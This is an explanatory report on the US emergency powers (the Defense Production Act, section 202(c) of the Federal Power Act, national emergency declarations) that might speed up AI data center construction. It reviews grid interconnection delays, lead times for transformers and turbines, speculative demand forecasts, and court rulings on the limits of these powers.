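# Emergency state powers over electricity, permitting and supply chains for AI data centers

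## What holds up the construction of an AI data center?

An AI data center is a building or campus full of specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Developers now often plan data centers that need hundreds of megawatts of power, and some that need a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) or more. One gigawatt is about the output of a large power station. Before the chips can run, a project needs land, permits, a grid connection and heavy electrical equipment. In the United States, several of these now take years to obtain.

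Governments have legal powers that can shorten some of the delays. The main American ones include the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defense orders ahead of others and pay to expand production, and section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Department of Energy (DOE) order emergency connections and deliveries of electricity. Federal agencies can also lease out land they control, shorten environmental review and press grid operators to connect large customers faster. How much these powers can help depends on which step is delaying a project and whether the federal government has any authority over it.

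### From land to running chips

A developer must first gain site control, which means buying or leasing the land and obtaining easements for power lines to cross neighbouring property. The county or city must then allow a data center on the site. Zoning times vary widely by place, and some places have halted data centers altogether. Utility Dive (2026), an electricity industry trade publication, reported that the National League of Cities counted at least 81 cities and counties with moratoria in August 2026.

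Air and water permits come next or at the same time. A data center generally needs an air permit if it burns fuel on site, in backup diesel generators or in gas turbines that supply its main power. State agencies issue most of these permits under federal clean air law. Projects that depend on federal permits, money or land may also need a review under the National Environmental Policy Act.

The sequence in which agencies review an application can matter as much as how long each review takes. Under an executive order that Governor Josh Shapiro signed in August 2026, Pennsylvania's environmental agency will review permits on a rolling basis for data centers above 25 megawatts whose developers accept state standards on power supply and costs. Developers who decline must obtain every local permit and any water authorisation they need before the state will consider their applications. Katie Blume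 of Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania told Utility Dive that speculative developers would not want to spend five years on permitting. Five years is a campaigner's guess at how long the slower route would take, because the order is too new for anyone to have measured it.

Major grid work takes longer than building the data center itself. *Flexibility-Aware Framework for Efficient Planner-Initiated Siting of Data Center* (2026), a paper on power-system planning, estimates that getting a campus site-ready takes about two years, while major work on substations or transmission lines takes roughly five to ten. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), which covers the power systems of AI data centers, reports that developers sometimes finish a data center they cannot connect as a result.

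Chips go in last, often in stages. Bobby Noble, who manages gas turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), writes that developers are building a growing share of AI sites in blocks of 20 to 40 megawatts, added over time. In Texas, 17 large projects, most of them data centers, had passed every technical check by August 2026 except the final approval to switch on. They will take about five years to reach their combined peak demand of about 6.6 gigawatts, so the opening date of a campus is a poor guide to when it will run at full size.

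A project's critical path is its longest chain of dependent steps, and the length of that chain sets the finishing date. Speeding up a step outside the chain does not make the project finish sooner.

When a campus needs a new transmission line, its completion date usually depends on the grid connection. If the line takes seven years, getting county zoning approval six months early doesn't help. A developer who plans to generate power on site may avoid that wait, but the completion date may then depend on when the turbines arrive.

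### The wait for the grid

Interconnection is the set of studies, agreements and upgrades that a customer must complete before drawing power from the grid. The developer files a request with the utility, and engineers simulate the grid with the new load. They check whether lines and transformers stay within their limits in ordinary conditions, how much current would flow in a short circuit, and how voltage would behave in the seconds after a fault. If the simulations show a problem, the utility designs upgrades, the two sides agree on who pays, and construction begins.

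Data centers make these studies harder. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia led data centers drawing about 3,800 megawatts to disconnect themselves. That was nearly 4% of the load on PJM, the regional grid operator for 13 states and the District of Columbia. The line's protection had worked normally, and PJM staff concluded that the data centers were too sensitive to changes in voltage. Losing so much demand at once makes voltage and frequency swing across a region. Engineers therefore have to study how a data center's electronics will react to grid disturbances as well as how much power it will draw. Thomas and Matevosyan (2026), in *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads*, find no agreement yet on which of these studies to require or who should run them.

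Their report, for the nonprofit Energy Systems Integration Group, also explains much of the delay. Many utilities still handle large customers through ad hoc procedures from a time when such requests were rare and demand grew slowly. These procedures often lack fixed milestones, deadlines and penalties for late withdrawal. Utilities and regional operators run separate processes and duplicate each other's work. According to *From Grid to Chip*, grid operators have also traditionally handled requests in the order they arrived, so a project that is ready to build can wait behind one that is not.

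Developers in some regions now wait as long as seven years to bring a large load online, according to *Large Load Reform* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. A large load here means a single customer with demand above 20 megawatts, the threshold in the Department of Energy's October 2025 proposal.

Grid operators are looking for faster ways to connect data centers. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, has proposed a fast-track study of about 90 days for qualifying data centers. Texas chose to study its projects in groups. The first group, Batch Zero, included about 300 data centers of 75 megawatts or more when Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections in 2026 and ordered an audit. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, set December 10 as its target for the audit and said it would miss the April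 2027 deadline for the Batch Zero study. Even after a 90-day study, developers would have to wait for the construction of any lines and substations that engineers found necessary.

Some of that construction may be avoidable, because a grid is short of capacity mainly at its busiest hours. *From Grid to Chip* cites an analysis in which the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new load, about a tenth of current national peak demand, if large customers accepted cuts of about 0.25% in their use. Data centers can technically do this by pausing work or switching to batteries and generators. It is less certain that their owners will agree, because utilities usually want the authority to make the cuts themselves.

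### Transformers, breakers and turbines

Transformers change the voltage of electricity. At a power station they raise it so that electricity can travel long distances with little loss, and near the customer they lower it to a level that equipment can use. A large campus needs big power transformers at its substation and many smaller distribution transformers near its buildings. It also needs circuit breakers, which cut the current when something fails, and switchgear, the cabinets of breakers and switches that route power around the site.

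The figure that people quote most for large transformers, 128 weeks, comes from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), where the consultancy gave survey averages for the second quarter of 2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* has newer numbers, and the trade newsletter Power Peak Digest has reported others from the same firm. For distribution transformers there is an estimate from Spencer Pederson of the National Electrical Manufacturers Association, who spoke to Utility Dive in 2026. Together with Noble's figures for turbines, they give these lead times, meaning the wait between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it:

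| Equipment | Lead time | Who gives the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformer | 128 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Power transformer | over 12 months for most, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| Transformer at a power station ("generation step-up") | 143 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| High-voltage circuit breaker | 2 to 3 years | Power Peak Digest, 2026 |
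| Switchgear | 44 weeks on average | Wood Mackenzie, mid-2025 |
| Distribution transformer | a year or more | Manufacturers' association in Utility Dive, 2026 |
| Large gas turbine | over 5 years | Noble, 2026 |
| Smaller gas turbine | 18 to 36 months | Noble, 2026 |

The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. It has since levelled off. It was 128 weeks in mid-2025, ten fewer than a quarter earlier, and Rystad found that waits and prices had largely stopped rising over the past year.

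Individual buyers can still wait much longer or shorter than the average. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported that analysts at the accounting firm PwC put waits for high-capacity units at up to four years. Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed in the trade magazine POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, denies that there is a shortage and says he can deliver a standard substation transformer in 12 to 14 months. He blames utilities' lists of approved vendors, which keep out unfamiliar suppliers. Tarver sells transformers, and he counts only from when the buyer approves the engineering drawings, so his figure is not directly comparable with the survey averages. But he may be partly right about purchasing rules, and a developer willing to accept an unfamiliar maker could plausibly save some months.

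Makers are slow to add capacity partly because each large transformer is nearly unique. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, a DOE presentation, says that factories make about 1.3 large units for each design, that the largest weigh around 400 tons and that few US manufacturers exist. Such work is poorly suited to an assembly line and requires engineers who can handle custom designs. The core also requires a special grain-oriented steel that is in short supply. A company that decides to expand can wait two to four years for the factory equipment alone, according to Megaproject, an industry news site. Tariffs of up to 50% on steel and copper have added to costs.

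Still, new plants are on the way. Siemens Energy expects to start producing large transformers in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's largest such plant running in Virginia by 2028. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the yearly US shortage of transformers for power stations will shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to about 140 in 2030. But it thinks the shortage of pad-mounted three-phase transformers, the boxes that feed large buildings, could grow.

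Gas turbines are scarcer still. They burn natural gas in compressed air and use the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. Utilities buy the largest models for power stations. Data centers mostly compete for small and mid-sized ones of 30 to 100 megawatts, according to EPRI experts in POWER's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix in 2030*. A developer planning to generate power on site may therefore wait closer to two or three years than the five cited in headlines.

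Gas turbine manufacturers have years of orders to fill. The American manufacturer GE Vernova (2026) reported in July that it had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved, while its yearly output was only just reaching 20 gigawatts. At that rate the orders would take almost six years to fill, though the company plans to make 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030. It was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026). Customers of its rival Mitsubishi Power waited two years just after the pandemic, but the company was now signing contracts for 2031 to 2034, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

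Rotor forgings, which are huge single pieces of shaped steel, and the blades in the hottest section, some of which makers must grow as single crystals of metal, partly explain why turbine output is limited. Few suppliers in the world can produce either part, and many already serve several turbine makers. The shortage is bad enough that makers have shipped some large turbines without rotors or blades, for workers to fit later on site. Qualifying a new supplier takes a long time, and a hasty choice can shorten the life of the part. A government priority rating could move one buyer ahead of another, but it would not increase the supply of blades.

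Manufacturers were also slow to expand for financial reasons. Orders for heavy-duty turbines in the United States reached 51 gigawatts in 2025, after averaging under 10 gigawatts a year for two decades, according to S&P Global. The last surge on this scale came in the early 2000s, and the collapse after it left factories idle. In March 2025 Semafor found manufacturers holding back on expansion for fear that the AI boom would end the same way. They have since begun to expand. BloombergNEF's *Global Gas Turbine Manufacturing Outlook* forecasts a rise in world manufacturing capacity of 35 gigawatts, to 102 gigawatts a year, by 2030, with three companies supplying most of the increase. By Noble's count, customers ordered 100 gigawatts in 2025, so that capacity would roughly match the current rate of orders but not clear the backlog. BloombergNEF also warns that weaker demand from AI or cheaper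 batteries could leave the new factories underused.

### Demand forecasts and speculative requests

Whether makers and utilities should build for all this demand depends on how much of it is real. The most widely cited forecast is from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the power grid. Its *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* projects that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, or 24% above the 2025 peak, and winter peak demand by 246 gigawatts. Utility Dive reported that new data centers account for most of the projected summer increase. Robb (2026), testifying to Congress for NERC in March, said that most of North America was at risk of energy shortfalls within five years.

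Other forecasts cover only data centers. Goldman Sachs put US data centers' power demand at 31 gigawatts in 2025 and expects it to reach 66 gigawatts in 2027. EPRI estimates that they could use up to 17% of the country's electricity by 2030. These forecasts aren't directly comparable with NERC's, which covers all types of customers and a longer period, but they all point to very fast growth.

NERC's ten-year forecast has also quadrupled in three years, from 55 gigawatts in the 2022 edition to 80, then 132, then 224. Some of that increase may reflect real changes in demand, but there is good reason to suspect that some of it comes from requests for projects that nobody will build. By August 2026, requests to connect to ERCOT's grid in Texas totaled about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centers accounted for roughly 90% of the requested capacity, and the 17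 projects closest to switching on made up about 1.4% of the total. *Speed to Power*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study (Kahrl and Frick 2026), reports that Oncor, one utility within ERCOT, had more than 180 gigawatts in its own queue in May. Georgia Power counted a little over 15 gigawatts in April, but it included only customers who had committed to take service.

Developers who don't know which utility can connect a project soonest have an incentive to apply to several, and where an application costs little, people without land, tenants or money can apply too. Chip supply is another limit, because projected load growth far exceeds what the available chips could use. The 474 gigawatts therefore measure requests to connect and are a poor guide to future demand. NERC's figure of 224 gigawatts is based on forecasts by utilities and grid operators, some of whom discount doubtful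 projects, by varying methods.

Engineers must study speculative requests even if nobody believes them, which delays the serious projects behind them. Utilities may also build lines that go unused, at other customers' expense, if they take the requests at face value, or will have too little capacity for real data centers if they discount them too heavily. Kahrl and Frick describe several remedies, including financial deposits, disclosure of duplicate applications, and a rule that a project must pass certain milestones before a utility counts it in a forecast.

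### Who decides what

Several levels of government share authority over a data center. Counties and cities control land use through zoning and building permits. States decide who may sell electricity to homes and businesses and on what terms, and their commissions oversee the utilities that sell it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), an independent agency, regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales. Regional grid operators such as PJM and MISO run the network and the power market under rules that FERC approves. Texas is an exception because its grid lies almost wholly inside the state, and the state's commission oversees the grid operator, ERCOT. On federal land, the agency or military service in charge decides who may build.

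The states and FERC have no clear division of authority over connecting large customers to transmission lines. FERC has long regulated the connection of power plants that sell into interstate markets, but Thomas and Matevosyan call its authority over the connection of customers less clear. This mattered little while demand grew slowly and in small increments. Reliability rules have a similar gap. When Thomas and Matevosyan wrote in mid-2026, a one-gigawatt data center did not have to register with NERC, although it can disturb the grid far more than a 20-megawatt wind plant. NERC is due to finish its first standards for such customers by the end of 2026.

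In October 2025, DOE asked FERC to settle the matter with a national rule, and FERC responded in June 2026 with separate orders to six regional grid operators. In its order to PJM, FERC acknowledged that states would keep control of retail sales and of "any siting decisions and construction associated with the large load project." A data center in northern Virginia needs service from a state-regulated utility, room on a network that PJM runs under federal rules that FERC can change, and approval from a county board, whose vote FERC has no power over. About a third of Americans live outside the regions that such operators serve, and there the rules remain largely up to each utility and its state.

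## What can a president do by declaring an emergency, and where does the law stop?

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares a national emergency can use special powers that Congress has already granted for emergencies in other statutes, but gains no general power to act. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, has counted 150 provisions that grant such powers, according to the Harvard Law School paper *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026). Many of these provisions have their own conditions, which the president must also meet.

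To declare an emergency, the president sends the declaration to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal) and names the legal provisions that he or his officials will use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. The National Emergencies Act does not define a national emergency or require any particular findings of fact. Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by its own vote, but the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot bypass the president's veto in this way. Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Donald Trump declared at the southern border in 2019, and he vetoed both resolutions.

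Many of the powers that could speed up an AI data center project do not require the president to declare an emergency. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, for example, the energy secretary decides whether an electricity emergency exists. The secretary can issue an order without a presidential declaration, and a declaration alone does not justify one.

### The energy emergency of 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In Executive Order 14156, *Declaring a National Energy Emergency* (2025), he called the country's energy supply "far too inadequate" and predicted that demand from "the next generation of technology" would make matters worse. The order has no provision on data centers themselves, but it affects them through their power supply. Its definition of energy includes oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal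 heat, but leaves out wind, sunlight and batteries.

Trump told agencies to use every lawful emergency power they had to speed up the siting, production and generation of energy. They had to identify projects that could use either the Army Corps of Engineers' emergency permits for work in wetlands and waterways or emergency consultation under the Endangered Species Act, and report on those projects at least every 30 days. If an agency thought it needed the Defense Production Act or eminent domain (the power to take private property for public use), it had to send the president a recommendation.

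The order created less new power than its title suggests. The National Emergencies Act requires a president to name the emergency powers to be used, and Trump named only section 2808 of title 10 of the US Code. That section lets the defense secretary build military projects that Congress has not individually authorized, in an emergency that requires the use of the armed forces. Trump did not state in the order that the energy emergency requires their use. For everything else, agencies had to rely on powers they already held.

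But officials can treat a declaration as a signal to use those powers more freely, and Kranz finds that they did. The Interior Department cut some environmental reviews from a year or more to a few weeks. DOE cited the declaration in a series of orders keeping old power plants open, and states and environmental groups are now challenging those orders in court. In January 2026 Trump renewed the emergency for another year in the Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026).

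Fifteen states led by Washington sued over the order in May 2025. They argue that Trump exceeded his legal powers and that agencies acted arbitrarily in carrying out the order (Climate Case Chart, *Washington v. Trump*). They did not ask for an immediate halt to emergency permits (The Daily Herald, *Trump energy emergency latest target for Washington AG*). In January 2026 they added the Interior Department to the case (Clark, 2026, *Blue states sue Interior for bypassing NEPA, ESA*).

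The government wants the judge, Jamal Whitehead, to dismiss the case. Its lawyers call the states' claims of harm "speculative" (Farah, 2026, *Blue states urge court not to end lawsuit against Trump energy emergency*) and argue that policy documents by themselves injure nobody. Seventeen other states support the order. Whitehead had not ruled as of October 2026, 17 months after the suit began. At a hearing that month, he asked how courts should handle "a single executive directive that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions" (Law360, *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions*).

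The government's objection has some force, because a state can more easily prove harm from a particular permit than from an instruction to issue permits quickly. Kranz also expects opponents to have the most room for argument when they challenge individual projects. That leaves the order in force for now, but a developer who builds with an emergency permit risks having a court cancel the permit later.

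### The main powers

The powers that matter most for data centers come from several statutes, and different officials hold them.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | What the holder can do | What the holder cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | President, who has delegated energy matters to the energy secretary | A finding that an order would promote the national defense | Make suppliers fill priority orders first | Obtain equipment that nobody can make in time; courts disagree about state permits |
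| Defense Production Act, Title III | President | A finding that industry will not supply an essential item in time | Pay for new production through purchases, loans and grants | Spend more than Congress has provided |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | DOE | A finding of emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity | Require temporary connections, generation and deliveries | Make permanent arrangements |
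| Federal Power Act, section 206 | FERC | A finding that existing rates or rules are unjust or unreasonable | Make grid operators change their rules | Control retail sales or the siting of a data center |
| Leases of military land | Army, Navy and Air Force secretaries | A finding that a lease would serve the public interest or national defense | Lease land that the service does not need for now | Supply the site with power or equipment |
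| Emergency procedures under NEPA | The federal agency in charge | A finding that urgent action cannot wait for a normal review | Shorten or postpone federal environmental review | Waive NEPA itself or any state or local permit |
| Military construction, section 2808 | Defense secretary | A declared emergency that requires the armed forces | Build military projects that Congress has not individually authorized | Spend beyond existing military construction funds |
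| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | A declared emergency over a threat largely from abroad | Block or control dealings in property with a foreign interest | Impose tariffs or control purely domestic property |

Only section 2808 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act depend on a declared national emergency. Congress must periodically renew the Defense Production Act, however, so a president could lose its main powers if they expire.

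### The steel mills case

The leading case on the limits of presidential power, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, also concerned industrial supply. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman feared that the armed forces would run short of weapons. He ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies' managers stayed on to run them for the government.

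Truman relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander in chief. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes. Two statutes, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, allowed some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions. The steel companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

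Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that judges still use. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has decided:

- When Congress has authorized the action, the president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and all those that Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events and on how Congress has responded.
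- When the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can then rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had provided other ways to deal with labor disputes. Making a transformer manufacturer fill a priority order under the Defense Production Act belongs in the first group, if the Act allows the order. Disputes over data centers are therefore likely to depend much more on how courts read particular statutes than on the president's own powers.

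### Major questions and the tariff ruling

Judges have grown warier of reading statutes broadly. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, the government needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political significance. The Court applied the doctrine to two of the Biden administration's pandemic measures. In 2022 it blocked a vaccination rule covering 84 million people, and in 2023 it stopped the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

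Trump's tariffs raised the same problem. He imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, after declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. On February 20, 2026, six of the nine justices held in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the statute does not authorize any tariffs. The government had collected more than $200 billion by then, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

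The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" the "importation" of goods. The majority replied that Congress explicitly mentions tariffs or duties when it delegates the power to impose them, and usually adds limits. In almost 50 years, no president had read the statute as granting that power.

Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for himself, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, rejected the government's argument that emergency statutes should be exempt from it. He repeated Jackson's warning from the steel case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies." Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the statute's ordinary meaning was enough. The Regulatory Review's article concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

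That may be right about the doctrine, but it does little to help a president who wants to stretch an emergency statute, because all six justices refused to read a major power into a general verb, whichever method they used. The size and novelty of the claimed power also still matter. Kranz doubts that a brief order to keep one power plant open would count as a major question, but she thinks a policy of keeping many plants open indefinitely might. Similarly, a court would probably see a priority order for one campus's transformers as routine, but not a claim that the same statute cancels building rules across the country.

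### Money and compensation

A president also needs money from Congress. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out only what Congress has appropriated, and declaring an emergency does not change that. Trump's energy order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The government can tell a manufacturer to serve one buyer first at little cost to the Treasury, but to build a substation itself, it needs funds that Congress has provided for such a purpose.

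Presidents have tried to get around this by using money meant for other purposes. In 2019 Congress refused to pay for most of Trump's border wall, and he declared an emergency partly to use military construction funds instead. Lower courts ruled against parts of the plan, but the Supreme Court let work continue during the appeals, and the government built sections of the wall. President Joe Biden ended the emergency before the justices could decide the case, so they have never settled how far a president can redirect money in an emergency.

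The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. During the Second World War, the government seized coal mines to prevent a national strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court held that the seizure of one company's mine was a taking, even though it was temporary, and that the government had to cover some of the mine's operating losses.

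Companies that only lose their place in the queue have a weaker claim to compensation. In October 1917 the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire 1918 production of steel plate, and one of its customers, Omnia, lost a valuable contract. The Supreme Court ruled in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing because it had taken the steel, not the contract. A utility whose transformer arrives a year late because a data center had a priority order would probably not be compensated either.

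### How broadly should courts read emergency powers?

In the tariff case, Solicitor General John Sauer argued for the Trump administration that courts essentially cannot review whether an emergency is real. The administration also reads the open-ended wording of emergency statutes broadly, arguing that Congress wanted presidents to have room to deal with events it could not foresee.

Broad wording in some statutes helps presidents. Section 202(c) lists several kinds of electricity shortage and then adds "other causes". The Defense Production Act applies to whatever is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

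The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued for this view in detail in *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). The office advises the executive branch on the law, but its opinions do not bind courts. T. Elliot Gaiser, who wrote the opinion, according to the Santa Barbara Independent, argues that the government may act for the national defense well before any danger arrives, and that Congress can give the president power to displace state law even if the statute doesn't mention state law.

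Kranz defends a narrower view, in which an emergency is sudden and temporary. She says the energy emergency rests on conditions that developed over years and has no obvious end. If demand from AI is expected to keep growing, she argues, the situation is closer to a "new normal". She also finds a real shortage hard to reconcile with the administration's decision to exclude wind and solar power and to halt offshore wind farms that could have supplied electricity.

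So far, judges have tended to side with the administration on whether an emergency exists and to be stricter about what the president may do in one. In 2020 a federal judge declined to decide whether there was an emergency at the border, because Congress had given courts "no guidance" on the question. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump without deciding whether the emergencies he had declared were genuine. Kranz expects courts to look more closely at whether the facts meet the conditions of each statute and whether an agency's stated reasons are its real ones. So for a data center, the wording of the statute behind an order will usually matter more than the declaration.

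### Could a president seize a private power plant?

A president who wanted to take over a gas-fired power station to supply a privately owned AI data center could not rely on the powers of the office alone. Truman tried that with the steel mills, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Declaring an emergency would help only if a statute allowed the seizure.

None of the statutes that come closest seems to let a president seize an ordinary gas plant for a private customer. The Defense Production Act once let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act still lets the president seize a plant whose owner refuses certain government orders, but the goods must be for military or similar government use. Under the Federal Power Act, a president can take temporary possession of a federally licensed hydroelectric dam when national safety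 demands it. The government can take over a nuclear plant, but only after Congress itself has declared a war or national emergency.

Eminent domain would be slower and more expensive. An agency would need money from Congress, a law that lets it acquire the plant, and a public use for the property. Taking a plant to supply one private company would invite a challenge over public use, although courts have often accepted economic development as one.

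DOE can more easily use section 202(c), which lets it require a plant to generate and deliver electricity without taking the plant from its owner. The order must be temporary and must respond to an emergency of the kind the statute describes, and courts have not settled how broadly to read that description. Seizing a plant that was already running would change who received its electricity without adding to the supply.

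### Could a president order a county to issue a building permit?

A direct order from the president to a county planning office would almost certainly fail. The federal government may not commandeer state or local officials, meaning it cannot make them carry out a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down on that ground a law that required local police chiefs and sheriffs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns. County planning offices have the same protection, and declaring an emergency does not remove it.

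The president might have more success by ordering the developer to build and then arguing that the county cannot enforce conflicting rules against the developer. The legal basis would be preemption, in which valid federal law displaces conflicting state or local law. Gaiser's opinion relies on the same distinction. Citing a 2018 Supreme Court decision, he explains that preemption works by giving private parties rights or duties, even when a federal statute appears to address the states directly.

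The administration has tested this approach on a pipeline in California. It had been shut since an oil spill in 2015, and state regulators were blocking its owner, Sable Offshore, from restarting it. Ten days after Gaiser's opinion, Energy Secretary Chris Wright used the Defense Production Act to order Sable to resume operations. His order cited the national energy emergency, according to the California Attorney General's complaint in *State of California v. Wright*.

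Three judges have since ruled in disputes over the pipeline:

- In April 2026 Donna Geck, a state judge, kept an injunction against the restart in place. She found nothing that allows a company under such an order to break other laws, the Miami Herald reported.
- In July Dolly Gee, a federal judge, dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County for denying it permits. Sable had not identified any existing contracts that would have to give way to priority contracts under the order. She did not decide whether the Defense Production Act can override local permits.
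- In August Stephen Wilson, another federal judge, refused California's request to block the restart. He held that the Act "implicitly provides authority to preempt state law".

California immediately appealed Wilson's ruling. Lawyers interviewed for *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States* (Goldberg, 2026) could not recall any federal appeals court deciding whether the Act can override state rules on energy projects. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, said that no court had read the Act as broadly as Wilson did, and that under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges don't have to defer to the government's novel interpretation. James Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the appeal could go either way.

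Even if Wilson's ruling survives, a data center would be a harder case. Wright's order concerned an existing pipeline and was justified by a need for more domestic energy. A data center consumes energy, so the government would have to show that the building itself serves the national defense. The Defense Production Act also deals mainly with contracts and the allocation of materials, and excusing a company from a county's building code goes far beyond telling it which orders to fill first. A power plant beside the data center would be closer to Sable's situation. Alex Hastings, a government contracts lawyer, told Goldberg that the administration might start issuing orders like Wright's for stalled new energy projects.

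State agencies would still keep some control. Coleman points out that they issue certain permits under federal statutes such as the Clean Water Act, so a president cannot set those permits aside merely by showing that federal law overrides state law. The same reasoning should apply to state air permits for a data center's gas turbines, which are also based on federal law.

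## Can the government move a data center to the front of the queue for equipment?

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, companies must accept the government's priority contracts and put them ahead of other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A transformer or turbine factory in the United States would have to comply. But a priority order only rearranges the queue, so moving one buyer up makes others wait longer.

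### How a rated order works

A rated order is a purchase order that carries a government priority rating. The Commerce Department's rules, known as the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, cover most industrial goods, and DOE has similar rules for energy. The process runs as follows:

1. An agency decides that a program promotes the national defense and authorizes a buyer to use a rating. The buyer can be the agency, one of its contractors or, with permission, another private company. A developer cannot simply rate its own orders.
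2. The buyer writes the rating and a required delivery date on the purchase order, signs it and certifies that it is for national defense use.
3. The supplier must accept the order if it can fill it, and may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It can refuse on a few grounds, for example if it does not sell the item or if the buyer will not meet its usual terms. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can.
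4. The supplier reschedules other work as far as necessary to deliver on time.
5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts and materials it needs, and its suppliers do the same.

The system has two ratings. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both. The Defense Department's leaders decide which programs receive DX and reserve it for the most urgent ones, such as the Trident nuclear missile. The department places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO, and an AI data center would most likely get a DO rating too. When two DO orders conflict, the one with the earlier required delivery date goes first, so a data center would not automatically overtake the military's existing orders.

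The fifth step matters a great deal for electrical equipment, because the shortage is often further up the supply chain, such as at the mill that makes a transformer's core steel or the forge that makes a turbine's rotor. A rating can apply to those companies if they are in the United States. But a manufacturer generally needs special permission to use the rating to buy machines for expanding its own factory.

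A company that willfully disobeys can be fined up to $10,000, and the people responsible can face up to a year in prison. The fine is tiny compared with the price of a large transformer, but the government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Under section 707, a supplier does not owe customers damages for delays that result from obeying an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines while military orders took priority. A jury awarded Eastern about $25 million, but a federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976. It held that the Act could protect the manufacturer even where officials had asked for priority informally. A transformer maker with a written priority rating would have a stronger defense.

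### Defense orders and energy orders

Section 101 contains two powers that could help a data center. Section 101(a) covers contracts that promote the national defense, which Congress has defined to include military and energy production or construction, homeland security, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Levin (2025), testifying to Congress, lists the broadening of this definition among the main changes to the Act since 1950, along with the decision to treat energy as a strategic and critical material under Title I.

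Section 101(a) also lets the president allocate goods, which means deciding who may have them or how they may be used. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep certain respirators and medical gloves from leaving the country. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market. A plan to ration the country's transformers would need these findings, but an order for one campus's transformers probably would not. H.R. 7688, a House bill to renew the Act, would limit control over a material's general distribution to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days.

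Section 101(c), which Congress added in 1975 after the Arab oil embargo, concerns energy alone. It allows priority orders and allocations "to maximize domestic energy supplies". The president, or an official acting for him, must make two findings:

- The materials, equipment or services are scarce, critical and essential to producing, transporting or conserving energy, or to building or maintaining energy facilities.
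- That work cannot reasonably be done without a priority order or allocation.

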